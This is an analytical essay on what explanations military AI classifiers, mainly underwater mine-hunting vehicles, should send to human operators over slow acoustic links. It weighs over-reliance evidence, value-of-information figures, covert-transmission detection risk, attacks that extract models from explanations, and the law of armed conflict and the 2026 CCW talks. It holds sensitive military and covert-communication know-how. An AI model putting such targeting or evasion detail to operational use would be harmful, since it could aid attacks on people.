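One theory that explains much of this mixed record is that people decide whether checking a result is worth the effort, so an explanation reduces over-reliance mainly when it makes checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) by having people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the answer easy to check. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that most explanations fail to improve decisions because they do not let people verify the answer.

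Checking a label is worthwhile when *pL* > *k*, where *p* is the operator's estimate of the chance that the label is wrong, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong label, and *k* is the loss from checking. Suppose a wrong label sends a second vehicle to a rock, which wastes 30 minutes, and the operator believes one label in ten is wrong. The expected loss from accepting a label unchecked is 3 minutes, so a 1-minute check is worthwhile but a 5-minute check isn't.

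An explanation can change *p* as well as *k*. If it reduces the check to 1 minute but also convinces the operator that only one label in fifty is wrong, the expected loss falls to 36 seconds, which is less than the check takes, so the operator stops checking. The general explanation that Dzindolet and colleagues used probably lowered *p* without making checks easier. A conversation with a language model may lower both *p* and *k*.

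The theory also helps explain why people in some experiments did much better than the aid alone. The percentages in the first two rows below are calculated from the published acceptance and rejection rates.

| Experiment | Aid alone | People with the least explanation | People with the most explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 70% | 62% | 74% (dashboard), 71% (conversation) |

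In the first two, people could compare the recommendation with other information on the same screen, and they had a rule for working out the right answer. In the last, people who were not specialists in drone security had a dashboard of network measurements, which gave them much less to check against.

But an easier check helps only if people do it. The recommender's mistakes were visible to the students in the vehicle-selection experiment, who still rejected only 73 percent of its wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. These results suggest that the problem is partly inattention, which a better explanation may not fix.

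Some researchers therefore propose cognitive forcing, which means designing a display to make people stop and think. The mine hunter's screen might show the snippet first and reveal the label only after the operator has recorded a judgment. The evidence for this approach is mixed. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues required people to give a first answer, but they still abandoned it too easily. In a study of radiologists that Kneusel and Mozer describe, highlights shown with the image made performance worse, while highlights shown after the radiologist's first reading had little effect.

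### Who took part, and what could they see?

People with military experience took part in only some of these experiments. Mine-hunting operators tested the heat maps, fighter pilots tested the target-classification aid, and soldiers tested the headset arrow. Chan's participants worked for a defense research agency, but they learned the identification task in a 45-minute training session. Most of the detailed figures on accepting and rejecting advice come from experiments with students, online workers and people with a background in AI.

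Operators' training could make explanations more or less useful. A trained mine hunter has seen many rocks and may spot a poor reason that a student would accept. But the mine hunter may also gain little from reasons that describe what is already obvious in the image, as the heat-map results suggest. Training can also encourage reliance on the system, as it did for the Patriot crew in 2003.

None of these experiments is described as using a slow or unreliable link. Chan's software used a simulated drone's sensors to recommend identities, but its reasons appeared on the screen complete and without delay, next to the ship's radar. An operator 20 kilometers from an underwater vehicle might receive the reasons without the image, or the image several minutes after the label. If explanations work by directing people to evidence they can check, they may work less well when that evidence is still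 on the vehicle.

The classifier's reliability also changes at sea, for example when the vehicle moves from a sandy to a rocky seabed. *From transparency to trust*, a PhD project at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, includes a planned experiment on whether explanations of military object detection lead to over-reliance when reliability changes in this way.

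## When is an explanation worth the cost of sending it?

An explanation can make operators more accurate and still be a poor use of a slow link. Sending it takes time that other reports need, uses power and gives an enemy more time to detect the vehicle. To weigh these drawbacks against the benefit, a navy has to express both in the same unit. In the mine example, a convenient unit is the cost of sending a second vehicle to inspect one contact.

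Decision theorists define the value of a message as the expected loss of the best decision without it, minus the expected loss with it:

*V* = minₐ E[*L*(*a*)] − Eₘ[minₐ E[*L*(*a*) | *m*]]

Here *a* is the operator's action, *L*(*a*) is the resulting loss, and *m* is the content of the message. The message lets the operator choose a different action for each possible content, instead of having to take the one action with the lowest average loss. If every possible content would lead to the same action, the message has no value, even if it is accurate. The formula assumes that the operator interprets the message correctly, but in practice an explanation that causes over-reliance can have negative value.

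### What is a snippet worth?

Suppose that inspecting a flagged contact incurs a loss of 1, whether or not it is a mine, and that missing a mine incurs a loss of 10. (All the values in this example are invented.) A flagged contact has a 15.5 percent chance of being a mine, so rejecting it without inspection has an expected loss of 0.155 × 10, or 1.55. The operator therefore inspects it and loses 1.

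Now suppose the vehicle sends a snippet, and that an operator judging snippets recognizes 90 percent of mines and 80 percent of harmless objects:

| The snippet looks like | How often | Chance of a mine | Best action | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mine | 31% | 45% | Inspect | 0.31 |
| A harmless object | 69% | 2.2% | Reject | 0.155 |

The expected loss falls to about 0.46, so the snippet is worth 0.54 inspections. Even a perfect explanation would be worth only 0.845 inspections, because the operator would still have to send a vehicle to the real mines.

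The result depends heavily on the cost of a missed mine:

| Cost of a missed mine | Best action without the snippet | Value of the snippet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reject | 0 |
| 5 | Reject | 0.39 |
| 6.5 | Inspect, by a narrow margin | 0.59 |
| 10 | Inspect | 0.54 |
| 20 | Inspect | 0.38 |
| 40 | Inspect | 0.07 |
| 45 or more | Inspect | 0 |

The snippet is worth most when inspecting an object and leaving it are almost equally good choices. If missing a mine is more than about 45 times as bad as making an inspection, the 2.2 percent chance that a harmless-looking object is a mine is enough to justify inspecting it, so the operator inspects regardless of what the snippet shows.

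That limit is lower than it seems. If an inspection takes half an hour, 45 inspections take less than a day, and missing a mine that could sink a ship is surely worse than losing a day of one vehicle's time. On these numbers, a navy that can inspect every flagged contact should do so and not use airtime on explanations.

If operators recognized 99 percent of mines in snippets instead of 90 percent, the limit would rise from 45 inspections to more than 400. Danckaers and Seto's check was too small to distinguish between those two rates.

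Snippets also help when there isn't time to inspect every contact. Suppose the second vehicle can inspect only 40 of the 116 flagged contacts before the ship has to move. If it inspected them in random order, it would find about 6 of the 18 mines. If it started with the contacts whose snippets looked like mines, it would find about 16. That gain does not depend on how much harm a missed mine would do.

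The example probably overstates how well operators would do on flagged contacts. The only harmless objects among these are ones that fooled the classifier, and many of them may look like mines to a person too. If the operator recognized only half of them as harmless, the snippet's value in the original example would fall from 0.54 to 0.28.

### What does sending it cost?

Three seconds of airtime matter little unless the link is full and another message has to wait. A plain contact report is worth about as much as the snippet that follows it, because it lets the operator inspect a contact that would otherwise go unnoticed, which reduces the expected loss from 1.55 to 1. But a 32-byte report is a sixteenth the size of Danckaers and Seto's 512-byte snippet, so it is worth about 16 times as much per second of airtime. A sensible queue would send all the reports first and use the remaining time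 for snippets.

Other vehicles may need that time. Hamilton, of the UK's defense research laboratory, points out that the amount of data underwater links can reliably carry limits how far autonomous vehicles can cooperate. Shinego, Menas and colleagues (2001), in *Underwater Acoustic Data Communications for Autonomous Platform Command, Control and Communications*, made the same point about mine hunting with several vehicles. The link also carries commands, which let the operator change a vehicle's task without interrupting it. A navy can make room for explanations by shrinking routine messages. Schneider, for example, compressed a vehicle's position reports by combining predictions of its movement with efficient coding, and used the method on a vehicle in service.

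Battery power is usually a smaller concern. If a modem draws 50 watts while transmitting (an invented figure), sending all 116 snippets takes about 5 watt-hours, which a vehicle running on 100 watts uses in three minutes. Making the explanation can use more energy than sending it, as with a heat map that needs 112 extra runs of the classifier, and so can moving the vehicle to get a better picture or link.

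How much time an operator can spend on explanations depends on the job. At half a minute each, 116 snippets take almost an hour to judge, which is worthwhile if they save 80 inspections. The operator of a counter-drone gun may have only 17 seconds to act, so can't spend half a minute on an explanation. Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, an interview sponsored by the defense company L3Harris, calls the human operator the "most constrained resource" in counter-drone work and warns that several sensors can raise separate alerts for one object. L3Harris sells software that merges such alerts, so it has an interest in the argument, but mine hunters face the same problem. A vehicle that passes an object three times should combine the detections before it attaches an explanation, so that the operator doesn't have to judge the same rock three times.

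### Who else can hear the message?

A message can reveal the vehicle that sent it even if an adversary cannot read it. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hiding Information in Noise* that encryption stops outsiders from decoding a transmission but does not hide that it took place. According to *Cooperative Target Detection with AUVs* (2025), an underwater vehicle and its mission face exposure and countermeasures once an adversary detects the vehicle's communications.

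Diamant and Lampe (2018), in *Low Probability of Detection for Underwater Acoustic Communication*, note that a receiver has to synchronize with the signal, correct for distortion and decode it, while an interceptor only has to detect it. The sender wants the intended receiver to be able to decode the message from far away, but an interceptor to be able to detect it only from close by, so they recommend comparing those two distances. Both depend on the local water, and the sender usually doesn't know where the interceptor is.

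Longer packets are easier to detect. Sending more slowly lets the vehicle use less power but makes the message last longer. Diamant and Lampe also cite a theoretical result called the square-root law. At a fixed risk of detection, the number of bits a sender can transmit grows only with the square root of the number of times it uses the channel. A snippet 16 times as long as a 32-byte report therefore needs 256 times as many uses. If the vehicle could hide the report in one second of transmission, it would need more than four minutes to hide the snippet equally well. The law assumes idealized noise and usually a secret shared by sender and receiver, so the real figures at sea will differ, but it shows why large explanations are much harder to hide than small ones.

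The short explanation described earlier fits into the unused part of the Micro-Modem's smallest packet. If the modem sends a whole packet either way, the explanation doesn't increase airtime or the risk of detection.

How much the risk matters depends on the mission. Shinego and colleagues considered acoustic communication completely clandestine in some areas and against some adversaries. A mine-hunting vehicle is already noisy because its sonar transmits constantly. The modem's signal may still carry farther, since lower frequencies travel farther through water. The Micro-Modem usually works at around 25 kilohertz, while the vehicle sonars in Shinego and colleagues' calculations work at 50 to 245 kilohertz.

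A navy can also measure the harm from detection in inspections. If losing the vehicle is as bad as 500 inspections, a snippet worth 0.54 inspections is worth sending only if it adds less than about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of losing the vehicle. At exactly that risk per snippet, sending 116 snippets would add up to a 12 percent chance of losing the vehicle. The calculation should also include the risk of not sending a snippet, because each unnecessary inspection puts a second vehicle into the lane, where an enemy can detect it as well.

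### What does the explanation give away?

Encryption protects a message's content in transit, but the ship then stores the message and may pass it on. A snippet shows how much detail the sonar can resolve, and a list of quality scores shows where it works badly. A minelayer who saw a reliability figure of 30 correct labels in 100 over rock would learn that rock is a good place for mines, and one who saw the classifier's reasons would learn which features it uses to identify a mine.

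Explanations can also reveal information about the model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. The attacks aimed to copy a model, find out whether a particular record was in its training data, or reconstruct private data from an explanation. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that explanations reduce the number of queries an attacker needs to copy a model.

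Many of these attacks would be hard to carry out against a mine-hunting vehicle because the attacker must query the model repeatedly, which an enemy listening to an acoustic link can't do. The more relevant cases in Oksuz and colleagues' review are those in which an attacker obtains an explanation generated for someone else, whether it was shared, intercepted or stolen. Limiting queries does little to prevent this, so the explanation itself needs protection, as the original data would.

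Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and that no defense always works. They propose measuring how well the same attacker does with and without the explanation. The difference is the harm the explanation adds, much as *V* is the benefit it adds. For a vehicle in hostile water, that harm may be small compared with the risk that an enemy recovers the vehicle and gets the classifier, any stored examples and the sonar.

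Sharing contacts with allies is harder because some of the facts an operator needs to judge a label may be secret. If a navy gives an allied ship the position and label but withholds the detection threshold, software version and trial results, the ally receives little more than "mine-like, 0.87". As a compromise, the navy could send a conclusion that already takes the secret facts into account, such as "inspect" or "reliability low here". The ally can act on that safely without learning how the navy reached it, but can't check the reasoning.

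### Which contacts should get a snippet?

The vehicle has to decide what to send before it knows how the operator would interpret the picture. The table below compares some simple policies for the 116 flagged contacts, again with a penalty of 10 for a missed mine. It assumes that the classifier gave 40 of them (10 mines and 30 harmless objects) a score above 0.8, and the other 76 (8 mines and 68 harmless objects) between 0.5 and 0.8. In the last row, the vehicle sends a shadow length with every report and adds a snippet only if the shadow length has not ruled out a mine.

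| Policy | Snippets sent | Airtime at 1,301 bits per second | Inspections | Flagged mines missed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never send | 0 | 0 | 116 | 0 | 116 |
| Send every time | 116 | 6.1 minutes | 36 | 1.8 | 54 |
| Send when uncertain (below 0.8) | 76 | 4.0 minutes | 61 | 0.8 | 69 |
| Send in growing detail | 67 | 3.5 minutes | 26 | 2.1 | 47 |

The policies with the lowest total loss also miss the most mines. A commander who finds two missed mines unacceptable has assigned too small a loss to each missed mine and should redo the calculation with a larger one.

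#### Sending every time

Sending a snippet with every flagged contact is simple and lets the operator learn what ordinary contacts look like, but messages on a shared channel can interfere with each other. In *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated four underwater vehicles chasing a moving target while an eavesdropper listened. The vehicles used passive sonar, which only receives sound and gives the target's direction but not its distance, so they needed each other's observations to locate the target.

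In a simulation of vehicles chasing a target, those that broadcast at every opportunity caught it more efficiently than those that never communicated, but some of their messages interfered with each other and could not be decoded. The most efficient vehicles learned when to transmit, and at what power, from how much each message helped the chase and the drawbacks of sending it. They transmitted more while the target's position was uncertain and less once they had located it. They were about 20 percent more efficient than vehicles using an earlier method that learned when to transmit but always used the same power. The simulation tested messages between vehicles, not explanations for a person, but the result supports the idea that being able to send a message is not enough reason to send it.

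#### Sending when the classifier is uncertain

This policy reserves airtime for the contacts that are hardest for the classifier. In the table, it sends a third fewer snippets but loses about a quarter of the benefit. The 40 contacts with high scores include 30 harmless objects, most of which the operator could have rejected by looking at a snippet.

A more serious problem is that the classifier can be confident and wrong. If the classifier in Lee and colleagues' forest-trail experiment had asked for help only when its vote was split, almost half of its errors would have gone unchecked. Similarly, if a classifier scored a new type of mine at 0.05, the vehicle would send no snippets of it, and the operator would take that to mean there was no mine.

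*A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding* (Daniels and Metaxas, 2022) describes a system that extracts properties a person can understand. If the system is confident, it assigns a label but still requests a person's confirmation. Otherwise, it tries to determine why it is not confident. It moves to a better viewpoint if it has seen too little, or requests a person's help if the scene is unlike any it has learned. Daniels and Metaxas demonstrated the system on indoor scenes and discuss a military drone as a possible application, where getting another view would use fuel and increase the risk that enemy troops spot the drone.

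The distinction is useful in mine hunting because another pass can help with a faint shadow but may do little for an object the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. However, detecting unfamiliar objects is also a classification task and can fail too.

Random checks can reveal errors that the classifier doesn't flag. Suppose the vehicle sends snippets of 44 of the 884 contacts it labeled harmless, or about one in 20, which takes a little over two minutes. If 2 percent of the contacts labeled harmless were mines of a new type, the operator would have about a 55 percent chance of recognizing at least one in the sample. Recognizing even one would be enough reason to stop trusting the "harmless" labels. The check is far less useful for finding an isolated mine, which has only a one-in-20 chance of being in the sample.

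#### Asking only questions that could change the plan

Uncertainty is also a poor guide to what to send when the operator's answer would make no difference. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) studies a robot that photographs the seabed for scientists over a slow link. The robot can't send every photograph, so it picks one at a time, and the operator says whether it is interesting. The robot uses the answers to predict where it will find more interesting things and plans its path to match.

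They compared several ways of choosing the photograph. One picked the photograph whose answer would teach the robot most about the operator's interests. Their own method instead estimated how much the robot would regret not having the answer:

regret = E[*R*(*τ*′; *D*′) − *R*(*τ*; *D*′)]

Here *τ* is the robot's planned path, *τ*′ is the path it would choose after hearing the answer, *D*′ is everything it would know by then, and *R* is the predicted number of interesting observations. If the answer would not change the path, the regret is zero. This is the value-of-information formula applied to a path instead of an inspection.

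In 69,120 simulated missions comparing the methods, the regret method always did at least as well as the others and collected up to 17 percent more reward than the next best. It was worse than the information method at learning what interested the operator, but better at using what it had learned. Its advantage shrank on fast links, where the robot could ask about almost everything, and on very slow ones, where it learned too little before the mission ended. A real mission could benefit less, because the simulated operator always gave the right answer and the only drawback to sending a photograph was losing the chance to send another.

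For the mine hunter, the method would favor questions whose answers apply to many contacts. Suppose 30 of the flagged contacts lie in one field of similar boulders. A snippet of a typical one could help the operator decide about all 30, whereas a snippet of an odd, isolated object would help with only one. But the same answer could lead the operator to dismiss a mine among the boulders, so it would be better to move the field to the end of the inspection list than to reject it.

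#### Sending on request

The operator may have charts, earlier surveys or intelligence that the vehicle lacks, and so may know better which snippets are worth sending. For example, a known wreck nearby could explain a dozen contacts. Sending snippets on request also avoids transmitting pictures that nobody has time to look at.

Each request needs a message in both directions, which takes almost half a minute over 20 kilometers, not counting the time to send the picture. The vehicle may have moved on by the time the request arrives, so it has to keep the snippet. The larger weakness is that an operator can ask only about contacts in the report. If the classifier confidently labels a mine harmless and the vehicle leaves it out, the operator won't know to ask about it. The count of rejected detections in the longer report format would help, because an unusually high number would give the operator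 a reason to ask for a few examples.

#### Sending in growing detail

In the last row of the policy table, the vehicle first sends a shadow length, which takes one byte. The operator can use this length to rule out half of the harmless objects as too tall or too short, but will also wrongly rule out 2 percent of the mines. The measurement alone is worth 0.39 inspections, which is almost three-quarters of the snippet's value, and is about one five-hundredth of the snippet's size.

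After the measurement has arrived, the snippet adds only 0.20, because the measurement has already ruled out many of the rocks the operator would have recognized in the snippet, so the values of two explanations can't just be added. The real overlap is probably larger, since an operator looking at the snippet would rely partly on the same shadow.

Sending an explanation in parts may also be easier on the operator. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people received each part of a simulated rover's explanation of its plan as it became relevant. They found this less mentally demanding than getting the whole explanation at once, and they preferred it, but neither result shows that they made better decisions.

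Zakershahrak and colleagues also had to make sure that later parts of an explanation didn't make the robot's earlier actions seem wrong, since this could confuse people. In mine hunting, however, the operator may need that kind of surprise. If the early part contains only evidence for the label, the operator may decide before the evidence against it arrives. The space reserved for evidence against the label should therefore be in the first few bytes.

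### Who should examine which contacts?

So far, the operator has judged only contacts that the classifier flagged, which isn't always the best way to divide the work. The table compares three arrangements for all 1,000 contacts, 20 of which are mines. It assumes that the operator has only the labels to go by, and recognizes 90 percent of mines and 80 percent of harmless objects from snippets, regardless of how the classifier labeled them.

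| Arrangement | Snippets | Inspections | Mines missed | Best when a missed mine costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator screens the flagged contacts | 116 | 36 | 3.8 | 2 to 45 |
| Second vehicle inspects every flagged contact, no snippets | 0 | 116 | 2 | 45 to 99 |
| Second vehicle inspects every flagged contact, operator screens the rest | 884 | 294 | 0.2 | 99 to about 3,500 |

In the first arrangement, someone inspects an object only if both the operator and the classifier flag it as suspicious. This saves the most work but adds the operator's misses to the classifier's. In the last, a flag from either is enough. When missing a mine would have very serious consequences, the snippets worth sending are therefore those of contacts the classifier labels harmless, but most systems send those of contacts it labels suspicious.

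The link could carry those 884 snippets in about 46 minutes at 1,301 bits per second. The operator would need more than seven hours to view them at half a minute each, and would find mines in only two. People easily lose concentration in such a task. Mines that the classifier missed may also be hard for a person to see, if they are half buried, for example, so the figure of 0.2 missed mines is optimistic.

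A navy can reduce this workload by dividing areas of the seabed, rather than labels, between operators and software. In *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, Tellez (2019) used sonar images from real mine-hunting exercises off the Belgian coast. Tellez divided the images between expert operators and software using a map, based on seabed texture, of where objects would be easy or difficult to recognize. *Underwater threat recognition* describes related work that also considered image resolution, grouped into pixels of up to 5 centimeters, 5 to 10 centimeters, and more than 10 centimeters. Both papers report that software and operators complemented each other.

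This kind of division suits a slow link because the vehicle can apply it without checking whether any particular label is right. If the operator handles the contacts on rock and the software handles those on flat sand, only the contacts on rock need snippets. On the rock, at least, this also protects against confident errors better than a rule based on scores. The operator still won't see a mine that the software misses on the sand, so random checks remain useful there.

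In *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014) compared several divisions of labor on data from a real mine search at sea, with people acting as operators. They measured recognition performance as a function of operator effort. A navy needs this comparison because an arrangement that finds one more mine by doubling the number of pictures may be worse than one that finds the same mine by choosing better pictures. They argue that existing systems could adopt their strategies at little cost or risk.

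Combining the operator's and the classifier's assessments of the same contact should in principle work better than requiring one or both to raise an alarm, because a confident assessment from one could outweigh an uncertain one from the other. If their errors are independent, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their separate d′ values. In the example, the operator's d′ is 2.1 and the classifier's is 2.6, which gives a combined d′ of 3.3.

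People don't usually get close to that ideal. In the experiments in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), people with an automated aid did about as well as the two least efficient strategies the researchers considered, and far worse than the ideal. A navy that wants the full benefit of both the operator's judgment and the sensor's classification may have to let software combine them.

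## What do law and military policy require the operator to be told?

The law of armed conflict requires people to check what they attack, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to send them an explanation. The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. For operations at sea and in the air, it also requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid harming civilians.

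The duty to verify falls on the person who decides, whatever the sensor sends. An officer who receives only "military vehicle, 0.87" has the same duty as one watching live video, but far fewer ways to carry it out. A duty to explain would fall on others, such as the engineers who design the message format or the ministry that buys the system.

Article 57 matters most when a label leads directly to a strike, so it matters less in mine hunting than in air defense or drone strikes. Navies normally identify an object before they destroy it, and inspecting a rock mistaken for a mine harms no civilians. The mine hunter's worst mistake, leaving a mine in a lane marked as clear, isn't an attack.

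### What is feasible when only a label arrives?

When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it defined "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The British definition doesn't specify which circumstances count, and there are at least three positions on this question.

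The first view concerns only the moment of decision. The UK also declared that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them at the time. On this view, an officer who has a label and no time to learn more may act on it after considering any other information at hand, such as radar or reports from other units.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is stricter. In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, it accepts that commanders rely on other people's information and can't know every target personally. But if there is even slight doubt, they must call for more information and, if necessary, further reconnaissance. For a sensor on a slow link, that could mean requesting a snippet or another pass. The UK presumes that a person is a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information.

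Neither the ICRC nor the UK gives its threshold as a number. If only 15.5 percent of flags are right, as in the mine example, the doubt is substantial by either standard. If 95 percent are right, the remaining doubt may meet the ICRC's threshold but not the UK's. An officer can't apply either threshold without reliability information, because a score of 0.87 doesn't show how much doubt is left.

A third position also considers what commanders did beforehand. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal. It concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets, with some discretion over which means to use. By this reasoning, a navy could not use the link as an excuse for sending only a label if 7 more bytes of evidence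 would have fitted into the same packet. The Patriot crew in 2003 could do little more in their one minute, but somebody could have given them the settings for the simpler identification code before the mission. The committee's conclusions are not binding, however, and they do not cover equipment that a ministry could have bought but the commander did not have.

### What do military policies add?

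Five policy documents, none of them a treaty, go further than Article 57 on understanding. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023. The Pentagon also adopted five principles for AI in 2020, and NATO adopted six in 2021. JSP 936 (2024) is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI. The 2023 political declaration on military AI began as a US initiative, and dozens of other states have endorsed it.

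| Text | What it requires | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Trained operators can readily understand the interface and see the system's status. | Design and training, partly the moment of decision |
| Pentagon AI principles | Relevant personnel understand the technology and its development. Experts can audit the data sources and documentation. | Design and records |
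| NATO principles | AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with procedures for reviewing it. | Design and records |
| JSP 936 | Relevant people understand the system and its outputs, and designers build in ways to achieve this. | Design and the moment of decision |
| Political declaration | Users learn the system's capabilities and limits and how to avoid automation bias (over-reliance on its results). Defense personnel can audit its methods and data. | Training, design and records |

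The Pentagon's principle of traceability refers to "relevant personnel", which can include an operator. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, summarizes the principle more narrowly, as a requirement that technical experts understand the system.

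JSP 936 comes closest to requiring an explanation with each result, because it requires people to understand a system's outputs, and a label is an output. But they need only understand it "appropriately", which leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever runs the program. Directive 3000.09 requires feedback on the system's status, but a display can show that the software is working normally without showing why it chose a label. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a survey vehicle that carries only sonar.

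None of the five includes a test of whether an explanation is faithful or helps people reject wrong results. A contractor could meet most of these requirements with a persuasive display that makes operators more likely to over-rely on the system, or with one that gives no reasons. For example, the Pentagon's counter-drone request requires compliance with the Pentagon's AI principles but does not require a confidence score.

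The American rules are also changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) says the memorandum also replaced National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. In Mondaq's summary, the memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", a list that does not include "traceable".

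A revised targeting doctrine approved by the Pentagon in April could change the operator's job. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a planned shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A person monitoring such a system needs enough information, early enough, to stop it, and over a long acoustic link an order to stop could easily arrive too late.

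### What did states agree in September 2026?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. On 5 September 2026, its 128 member states agreed by consensus on a text about lethal autonomous weapons, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The text is not binding, but it could become the basis for a treaty.

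A sensor that only reports to a person is not an autonomous weapon. But the text describes such weapons by what a system can do, not by its main purpose, as Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the talks, explained on the last evening in a session transcribed by the United Nations. A drone that an operator usually guides would therefore probably count if it can find and attack targets by itself when jamming cuts the link. It might not count if the operator had already chosen the particular group of vehicles to attack.

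In den Bosch summarized the adopted text a week later, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and it specifies how people are to exercise them. People must also be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Testing and training can provide that understanding before a mission, so an operator could have it without learning why the weapon selected a particular target.

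The order of the words may matter too. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The day before the agreement, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. In "control and human judgment", "human" modifies only "judgment", so a state could argue that software may exercise some of the control. Türkiye declared before the adoption that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control.

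#### The dispute over explainability

The July 2026 draft went further by requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted states to keep this requirement because it helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

Automatic transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that delegates argued about the four terms in the final week. Pakistan's delegate said that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behavior is predictable and reliable, and that investigators can hold someone accountable afterward only if that behavior is traceable and explainable. The US delegate replied that there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon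 system", because humanitarian law contains no such rule. The United States was willing to use some of the terms if the text tied them to existing rules, such as the one on precautions. Russia objected that nobody had defined the terms and offered to work on definitions.

Both objections have some merit. Article 57 does not mention understanding, and a heat map can be called an explanation whether or not it accurately shows how the classifier chose its label. But the American position is compatible with a duty to explain in some cases. If an operator can't verify a target without knowing the basis for its label, the rule on precautions is a reason to send that basis.

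The delegates also disagreed about a draft clause that required states to review the legality of changes affecting how a weapon identifies or selects targets. Pakistan supported it, while the United States wanted to delete it or limit it to changes that could affect when the weapon's use is lawful. If engineers retrain software between flights, as in the F-35 test, the broader clause could require frequent reviews. These reviews might also produce up-to-date reliability information for operators.

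On 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a compromise that kept the disputed terms and added clarifications. However, states would now have to ensure only that a weapon "can be understood" because, as he explained in the United Nations transcript, actual understanding is hard to guarantee. The next day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that opposition from the United States and Russia had put an agreement in doubt.

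The adopted text contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. Citing *The Washington Post*, IANS reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day and removed a requirement for human review of AI-identified targets before an attack. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In den Bosch defended the result as a compromise that no single delegation would have preferred.

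The loss of the review requirement probably matters more to operators than the loss of the word "explainability". A state could have met much of what the July paragraph required with test reports and logs. But a duty to review each target would have applied at the moment of decision, so states would have had to consider what the reviewer needs to see.

Explainability could still return. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

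### A display that requests the officer's help

Anneken and colleagues describe an imaginary display that would meet many of these requirements. A submarine on a surveillance mission scans the horizon with a camera on its mast. The software detects three vessels and labels two of them civilian. It can't classify the third as civilian or military, so it puts a red box around it and warns the officer that it needs help. The screen shows the confidence for both labels and the danger of each mistake. Labeling a military vessel civilian could harm the submarine, and labeling a civilian vessel military could harm civilians.

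The officer clicks to open an analysis, and the software logs the click. The analysis has a heat map for each label, along with the vessel's distance, course and speed. It also includes simulations in which a warship on this course would be about to attack, while a fishing boat would only be at risk of a collision. The heat map for "military" highlights the bow. The officer zooms in, recognizes a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the boat's way.

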